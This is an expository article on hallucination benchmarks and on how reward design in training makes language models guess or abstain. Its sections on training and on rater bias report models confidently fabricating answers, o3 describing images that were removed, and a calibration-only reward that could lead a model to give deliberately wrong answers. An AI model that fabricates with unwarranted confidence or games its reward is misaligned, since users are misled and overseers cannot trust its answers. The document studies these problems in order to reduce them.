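SimpleQA, the test used in the earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, grades responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so anyone can calculate an error rate as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is still often the headline figure, despite the intentions of the test's creators, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

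Their own runs from February 2026 show how much this choice matters. They gave four models the questions without stating how they would score the answers. The error column below is the difference between accuracy and net score:

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 |

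Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy but second on net score. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both, so reporting accuracy alone would not have improved its rank. But its 71% accuracy does not show that it answered nearly all the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining them. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend this as a controlled comparison of the models.

Web search makes SimpleQA much easier. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search and estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. A developer could accurately report the 95.1% without telling readers how the model behaves when search finds nothing.

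Developers also publish fabrication results in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) uses the net score. Kalai and colleagues consider this score arguably better than accuracy, although its 50% threshold doesn't suit every use. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini reports SimpleQA errors as well as accuracy.

A model's measured hallucination rate can vary greatly with the choice of test. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5 card for a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without web access. LongFact asks for long answers on topics that the web covers thoroughly. GPT-5 got 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrong because SimpleQA asks about obscure details. Both numbers are accurate, but a card with only the LongFact result would make the model look much better. The developer chooses what goes into its card, so if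 a test is missing, the developer may never have run it or may have left out the result.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous, too easy or too dependent on the wording of one source. Each question needs a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number.

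The model gets no search or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model sorts each response into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

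Artificial Analysis uses these counts to calculate the accuracy, hallucination rate and net score introduced earlier. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstaining responses, the hallucination rate is i / (p + i + a) and the net score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a). The net score runs from −100 to 100, and the firm originally called it the Omniscience Index. The firm generally asks each question once, but ten repeat runs on a sample of models produced almost identical scores.

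At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the launch results. The last two columns come from multiplying out the rounded figures in the other two, so they are approximate:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
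| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 (high) and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 was wrong on about 600 more questions. Somewhat more than half of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, a smaller share than its 81% hallucination rate might suggest.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score was below zero because it had too few correct answers to offset its errors. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say it rarely arises in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

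The rates don't carry over to everyday use. Artificial Analysis chose questions that are difficult for leading models, so they produce more errors than typical questions would. But the instructions encourage abstention, and chatbot users seldom add that a wrong answer is worse than none. The results are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

### GPT-5.5 and version 1.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that Artificial Analysis measured the model's accuracy at 57%, the highest on the test so far. The site puts its hallucination rate at nearly 90%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 (high).

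GPT-5.5 failed to answer only 43% of the questions correctly. If its hallucination rate was between 85% and 90%, it gave wrong answers to 37–39% of all questions, about ten percentage points fewer than GPT-5 (high). Its net score would be close to 20, far above any model's at launch. So GPT-5.5 made fewer false statements than its predecessor because it knew more, but it was just as ready to guess when it didn't know. A user who can't tell whether it knows or is guessing has little reason to trust any particular answer.

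In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that most models could already answer, dropped the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the firm warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those from the original.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* table, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Argon isn't in the top three, where third place is 46. Because the net score subtracts errors and Argon made so few, a score of 46 or less means that it got fewer than half of the questions right. It seems to have achieved its low hallucination rate largely by declining many questions.

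Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference implies wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's figures imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers to about 5% of questions. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 would therefore give about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. That is a bad trade for someone looking up drug doses, but it may be a good one for a pub quiz.

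### Did a place in the index change anything?

If scoring rules shape models, adding a penalty for errors to a prominent ranking should make developers train models to guess less. The addition of AA-Omniscience to the Intelligence Index offers a rough test of this. When Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper in November 2025, the index combined ten other tests. The Decoder reports that version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience and other new tests, and dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. Mammoth Times' *The Great Convergence* (2026) dates that version to 8 January 2026. VentureBeat presents the overhaul as a response to tests that top models had already mastered, so reducing fabrication may not have been the main reason for it.

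The test has made up a small share of the index since then. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced weights of 8% for accuracy and 4% for the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. In version 5.0.1, the weights are 10% and 5%.

At first sight, giving accuracy twice the weight seems to favour guessing. It doesn't always. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and abstains on the rest. These results contribute 10 points to its index score: five for accuracy and five for avoiding hallucinations. It then decides to guess on 100 of the questions it had declined:

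- If 40 guesses are right and 60 wrong, accuracy rises to 54% and the hallucination rate to 13%. The contribution falls to about 9.75 points.
- If 60 guesses are right and 40 wrong, accuracy rises to 56% and the hallucination rate to 9%. The contribution rises to about 10.15 points.

Guessing raises this model's score only when it is at least about 50% sure. The break-even point differs for other models because the hallucination rate depends on how many questions they get right. If the whole 15% went to accuracy, both sets of guesses would raise the score. The penalty therefore gives a reason to abstain, but it is worth only a quarter of a point on an index of 100, and a developer could gain more by improving the model's coding results.

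Hallucination rates did not all fall after the test joined the index. GPT-5.5, released more than three months later, had a rate at least as high as GPT-5's. Inclusion in the index therefore wasn't enough to bring OpenAI's rate down by April. This doesn't show that the index had no effect, because GPT-5.5's training may have been well under way by January.

Google's results point the other way. At launch, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate at more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, or around 80% or higher. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon was at 4%. The question sets differ, and the firm changed the model that grades the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. In August it made further changes to grading, which raised index scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Such changes are unlikely to account for a drop from around 80% to 4%, so Google's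 models very probably did become more willing to abstain.

It is unclear whether the index caused this. Kalai and colleagues had published their argument against accuracy scoring in September 2025, two months before the test existed. Business customers may have complained about false answers, or Google may have found a better training method for unrelated reasons. The order of events isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help if Google explained why it changed its training. Results for the same models on other fabrication tests would also help, because a model trained mainly to do well on AA-Omniscience should improve much more on that test than on others.

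Direct training on the questions seems a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis keeps most of them private. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the two sets were about equally difficult then. If a gap opened up later, it would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions.

### What short questions miss

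All these tests score short answers against a key. Many people instead ask assistants for explanations with sources, then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

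For law, research and medicine, a program picks out individual claims with their citations and checks each one in two steps. It looks for the cited source, then reads the text, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

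Programming answers seldom have citations, so a model with web access checks the whole response for software packages, functions or options that don't exist. One such error makes the entire response count as a hallucination.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other three fields, plus all 200 on programming. Their results therefore come from 500 of the 950 questions. These are the rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search:

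| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, but the benefit varied widely. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search.

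In the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated false references from content that the cited source didn't support. Search reduced false references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT. False references fell more in proportion, by about four-fifths in both models, compared with 65% and 30% for unsupported content. In percentage points, unsupported content fell at least as much because it started much higher.

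Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear across the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also could not open PDF files from the links they found. Even with search, many answers therefore cite a real, relevant source for a claim it doesn't make. These errors are arguably harder for a user to catch than an invented title, which a quick search would expose.

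A true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong source, so 60% is not the share of statements that were false. Because the prompts demand citations, a model without search must either recall references from memory or ignore the instruction. The averages also combine individual claims in three fields with whole responses in programming. The automatic judge is imperfect too. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on references and 88% on content. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time, so some of these claims are hard even for people to judge.

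Longer conversations show how hallucination rates change from turn to turn, which single questions can't. In the three fields with citations, rates tended to rise in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, apparently because the model builds on its own earlier answers. In programming, rates tended to fall, probably because follow-up questions there are usually narrower.

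More reasoning before answering did not consistently reduce errors. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

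In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* proposed a similar comparison to separate failed recall from a learned reluctance to abstain. The result suggests that models can often recognise something entirely unfamiliar and decline to answer. They seem more likely to hallucinate when a name is faintly familiar, because a guess then has some chance of being right. However, the two kinds of question may not be equally hard to recall, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes.

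## Experiments on models: what changes when the score or the reward changes

Google's models became more willing to abstain after Artificial Analysis added a penalty for errors to its index, but too much else changed in the same months to know why. An experiment can change the scoring while holding the model fixed. Kalai and colleagues ran one in February 2026, using SimpleQA and the four models whose accuracy and net scores they had already compared. They wanted to know whether a developer who turned on a working safeguard against fabrication would see the model's score rise or fall.

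### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

The safeguard needs no retraining. The model answers each question twice, independently, then receives the question again with both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know". Like the method of Farquhar and colleagues, the safeguard relies on invented answers varying more than remembered ones.

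These are the results when the questions did not mention how answers would be scored, with error rates calculated as before:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Error rate | Error rate with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. Accuracy counts only right answers, so all four models score lower on it with the safeguard. All four net scores rise, with GPT-5's going from 5 to 28. A penalty of a little over half a point per error would be enough to make the safeguard worthwhile for every model in the table.

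A developer might also reject the safeguard because it takes three calls to the model instead of one, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that more effective and cheaper methods exist. But any method that works by abstaining will lose some right answers, so developers will still have a reason to reject it wherever accuracy is the main measure.

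### Stating the score in the question

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an open rubric. Each question now came with a statement of how much credit an abstention would earn, set to match penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. The table gives the scores for the two lowest penalties, as points per hundred questions:

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with safeguard | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with safeguard |
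|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

With the scoring stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions were never to abstain, so the safeguard instead had the model compare its two answers and return the better one. A developer could do the same on an ordinary accuracy test and would probably gain a point or two there as well. The open rubric is useful mainly because it lets the system identify which behaviour the questioner wants. Without it, a developer has to choose one behaviour for all questions, and the one that protects users loses points on the test.

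Telling the models how their answers would be scored also changed their behaviour when no safeguard was in place. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 when the question included the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess, so its usual caution had kept it from giving right answers to nearly a tenth of the questions.

The same instruction reversed the ranking of the two small OpenAI models. o4-mini led GPT-5-mini by 20.6% to 16.0% on the ordinary test, but GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2% when both were told that only correct answers counted. GPT-5-mini's lead is small but too large to be plausibly due to chance. This suggests that o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often rather than having more knowledge.

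On the ordinary test, GPT-5-mini had mostly declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, and it received no credit for doing so. Under the open rubric it answered about 2,700 more questions, getting about 250 more right and 2,400 more wrong. Roughly 9% of the added answers were correct, compared with 43% of its earlier answers, though this comparison is approximate because some of the earlier answers may have changed too.

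Kalai and colleagues report that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Without the safeguard, however, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, so less than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models still answered too often, and would have scored higher by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error therefore helps only as far as the model can estimate its chance of being right.

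Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people using an assistant rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary tests are closer to real use than open rubrics. Someone who asks what "PGGB" stands for won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to avoid guessing only when the prompt mentions penalties. A developer could put a threshold in the assistant's standing instructions, but the experiment did not test that.

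These models were the same in every condition, so the experiment is evidence about what a developer has reason to adopt. OpenAI also claims that models "will keep learning to guess" while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Testing that claim requires training models under different rewards.

### How a right-or-wrong reward trains guessing

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the same rule as binary grading, so training can raise the average reward by replacing abstentions with guesses.

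A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how this happens. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes responses with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable.

If a right answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, a group of eight responses with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions has an average reward of 0.125. The wrong answers and the abstentions fall below that average by the same amount, so the algorithm discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as an invented date. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, every response scores 0, which is also the average, so the algorithm favors none of them. Training therefore discourages abstention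 on questions the model sometimes gets right, and never encourages it on questions the model always gets wrong. Scoring errors and abstentions at −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward. Its abstentions quickly fell to almost none.

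OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes a test whose questions have no right answer because they refer to images that testers have removed. The earlier model o3 described the missing images 86.7% of the time. This result is consistent with the explanation that a right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to admit that an image is missing, but the test can't identify the cause. A model might also have learned from its training examples that prompts about images always include one.

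### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, changed one number in the reward, so that a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group of eight responses with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5. The abstentions score above that average, so training makes them more probable. With six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.625, so the abstention scores below it and becomes less probable. The algorithm therefore encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, the same 50% threshold as in the net score.

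They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets. Each test ran with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table shows averages over the four sets. The abstention rates are what remains after right and wrong answers:

| Model | Reward in training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
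|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
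| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The clearest evidence that the reward itself can cause guessing comes from comparing the two trained versions of each model, which differ in how the reward treats an abstention. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward almost never abstains, while the other abstains on between a third and two-thirds of questions. In three of the four settings, the right-or-wrong reward also produced more errors than the model had made before training.

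The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. Llama with documents gave 7.8 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 28.9 fewer wrong ones, so the share of its answers that were right rose from 52% to 70%. A developer choosing by accuracy would still have picked the right-or-wrong reward in all four settings.

The accuracy loss from the three-valued reward looks smaller when measured against the untrained models. Llama with documents gained almost seven points of accuracy even with that reward, and the other three settings lost between one and four. A developer who started with an untrained model might therefore see little or no loss, and would notice it only by also training a version with the other reward.

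Wei and colleagues also tried paying more or less for an abstention. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention worth a makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. These are the results for Llama on CRAG, where accuracy again follows from the other two columns:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
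|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that zero is best, since it gives the highest net score. But the net score also gives zero for abstaining, so this version was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. If an error loses 3 points, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 3.1 to −1.6, as the theory predicts. The theory fits less well when the penalty is only a third of a point, where the version trained with zero still beats the one trained with −0.5, by 50.1 to 48.7. A developer can use the reward to make a model more or less cautious, but can't expect the model to hit an exact threshold.

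Some evidence suggests the trained model abstained selectively, although a model could also score well under such a reward by abstaining at random. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the other 15.5%, while the version trained on a right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, school mathematics problems unlike anything in its training, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

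An older approach, R-Tuning, did much worse on GSM8K. It trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has been found unable to answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right. After this training on CRAG, a model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before. It seems to have learned to abstain habitually, without learning when to. Adding a reward for abstaining on the relabelled questions during reinforcement learning also lowered the average net score slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model learns.

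### Rewarding honest confidence

Rewarding abstention leaves the model with two options, to answer or to decline. It can't express partial doubt, such as "probably 1977". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer and made that figure part of the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

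- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

The squared terms are the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence gets a penalty of 0.81. The penalty for a wrong answer given with 10% confidence is only 0.01.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating q = p. That reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also has a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right.

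The second property is easy to lose. Damani and colleagues warn that a reward for calibration alone can lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, since those are perfectly calibrated. Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. It fails with the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest forecasts, because that score's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, marked 50%, would earn −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer marked 0% would earn 0. With the Brier score, the same answers would earn 0.25 and 0, so the sincere attempt would earn more.

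They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of these questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so that the model would meet cases where it ought to be unsure. Calibration errors below are in percentage points:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
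|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than one point. In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, it fell by 0.2 points, and calibration error was 10 instead of 26. Reporting confidence honestly reduces accuracy less than abstaining does, because the model still answers every question and so keeps its lucky guesses. A developer who judged models only by accuracy would have little reason to object to honest confidence reports.

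After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives its calibration error as 37, which is what a model would get if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63.0% of the time. The same calculation matches the results on the other six tests. Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one. The result was 0.50, no better than chance, and RLCR raised it to 0.69 on HotpotQA. The right-or-wrong reward did not depend on stated confidence, yet the model trained on it claimed near-certainty when asked how confident it was. This finding addresses a gap in the theory, where binary grading explained guessing better than it explained confidence.

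Asking a model to think about its doubts reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward had to list possible flaws in its answer before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34. The RLCR model had an error of 9 without that step.

A model trained with RLCR still gives users false answers, along with a confidence score that the developer may not display and the user may ignore. A developer could instead have the assistant withhold any answer below a chosen confidence. The developer could then set a 90% threshold for drug doses and a 30% threshold for quiz questions without training a new model, which isn't possible with the three-valued reward. But the assistant would again withhold some correct answers.

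The confidence figures are not accurate enough for this to work outside the training domain. A calibration error of 21 points is large, and Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tests the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. One variant of the mathematics model, which was first trained to imitate written examples of doubt, was better calibrated but got only 43.8% right on other tests, compared with 52.5% after right-or-wrong training. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made it forget some of what it had learned.

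### Calibration and abstention after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. That comparison is now dated, covered only one model, and measured the model's internal probabilities, which users don't see.

Later work by Damani and colleagues, however, cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. So post-training might damage the calibration of a model's probabilities but leave its stated confidence usable. The pretrained model in the RLCR experiment showed the reverse pattern. Pretrained models tend to have well-calibrated probabilities, but this one's stated confidence was off by 53 points. Pretrained models haven't been trained to report their confidence, so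 their stated confidence may have no calibration for post-training to damage.

In the RLCR results, the effect of right-or-wrong training on calibration also depended on the test. On HotpotQA, the training task, calibration error fell from 53 to 37, but only because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed the same. On the six other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 40 to 46, which a developer who checked only HotpotQA would have missed.

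Training in reasoning may also weaken abstention. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers usually train them with right-or-wrong rewards. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes questions that have no answer. Damani and colleagues summarise its findings: models in general struggled to abstain when they should, and training in reasoning often made this worse. Wei and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) on how right-or-wrong rewards penalise abstention. In their own experiment, changing the reward was enough to preserve abstention under the same algorithm, which makes the reward a more likely cause than reasoning itself.

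Damani and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that seem to point the other way. In these studies, reasoning models became better calibrated by thinking slowly or examining their own answers, although one study also found that deeper reasoning could make models more overconfident. These findings are compatible with AbstentionBench, because stating a good confidence figure and declining to answer are different skills. A model can work out that it is probably wrong, report 20% confidence if someone asks, and otherwise give the answer with no caveat. Training that scores answers only as right or wrong doesn't reward it for adding a caveat or declining to answer.

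### From small models to commercial ones

The main results of both training experiments come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on one narrow type of question with a clear right answer. A commercial training run is much larger and mixes many kinds of task. A developer might reward abstention on factual questions but still use right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics and programming, where there are far more problems that a program can check. Neither experiment tested such a mixture, in which the habit of always attempting an answer could spread from those tasks to factual questions. A reward model trained on human choices may strengthen that habit if raters prefer definite answers.

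The effects carried over well to new material, which is encouraging for training runs that cover thousands of kinds of task. Training with the three-valued reward on CRAG alone reduced errors on three other sets of questions and did not harm performance in mathematics. RLCR halved calibration error on tests the model had not been trained for.

Released models can still abstain after commercial training. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA's questions, and its later guesses showed that it would have got most of those wrong. Net scores have also risen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an earlier AA-Omniscience ranking from Jackson and colleagues with 44, whereas GPT-5 (high) scored −10 at the test's launch. But the rise may come largely from models knowing more, as it did with GPT-5.5, rather than guessing less.

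A developer could settle this by training two copies of a large model that differ only in how the reward treats an abstention, then publishing the accuracy and error rates of both. The comparison would also show how many points of accuracy a developer gives up by releasing the model that abstains more. Outsiders can't settle the question by testing commercial models, because those differ in far more than their rewards.

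## Studies of human judgement: why raters and users favour confident answers

When raters can't tell which of two answers is true, they may tend to pick the one that sounds more confident. A reward model trained on their choices can then pass that preference to the assistant. Researchers have tested each step, mostly in 2023 and 2024 on models that developers have since replaced. The best recent evidence concerns the reward model.

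### What raters overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

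Effort probably explains part of this. Raters agreed closely on whether a text was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64), which takes more work to check. First impressions seem to matter as well. When the researchers included texts written for a different prompt, raters marked them as less factual, even though a mismatched prompt doesn't make a text's claims less true.

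In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, most in assertive texts and least in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. One weakness is that the people who did the checking had also devised the hypothesis, but the result fits the idea that raters who can't easily verify a claim use its tone as a guide.

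Cautious texts also got the worst overall ratings, and assertive ones did slightly better than the rest. These ratings are weaker evidence about tone, because the cautious instruction told models to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater with no bias against doubt could still mark that answer down for not addressing the question. The finding about overlooked errors is more reliable, because Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of that comparison.

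### Doubt in the preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in data that developers train models on. They examined four public datasets of chosen and rejected texts that were used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

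Expressions of doubt were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% vs. 4.47%), and so were expressions of certainty (2.95% vs. 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than texts expressing certainty. They chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty.

These annotators marked down doubt but did not reward claims of certainty, and they rated plain statements highest. That is enough to favour confident fabrication, because a fabricated answer is usually a plain statement. For example, DeepSeek said that "PGGB" stood for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" without claiming to be certain.

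The differences are small, however, and the texts in each pair differed in more than their expressions of doubt. An answer that begins "I'm not sure" may lose because its writer knew less. Doubt and rejection are therefore slightly correlated in this data, but the counts can't establish that annotators rejected texts because of the doubt. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, judging by its name, so its choices may be weak evidence of what people prefer.

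### How reward models score doubt

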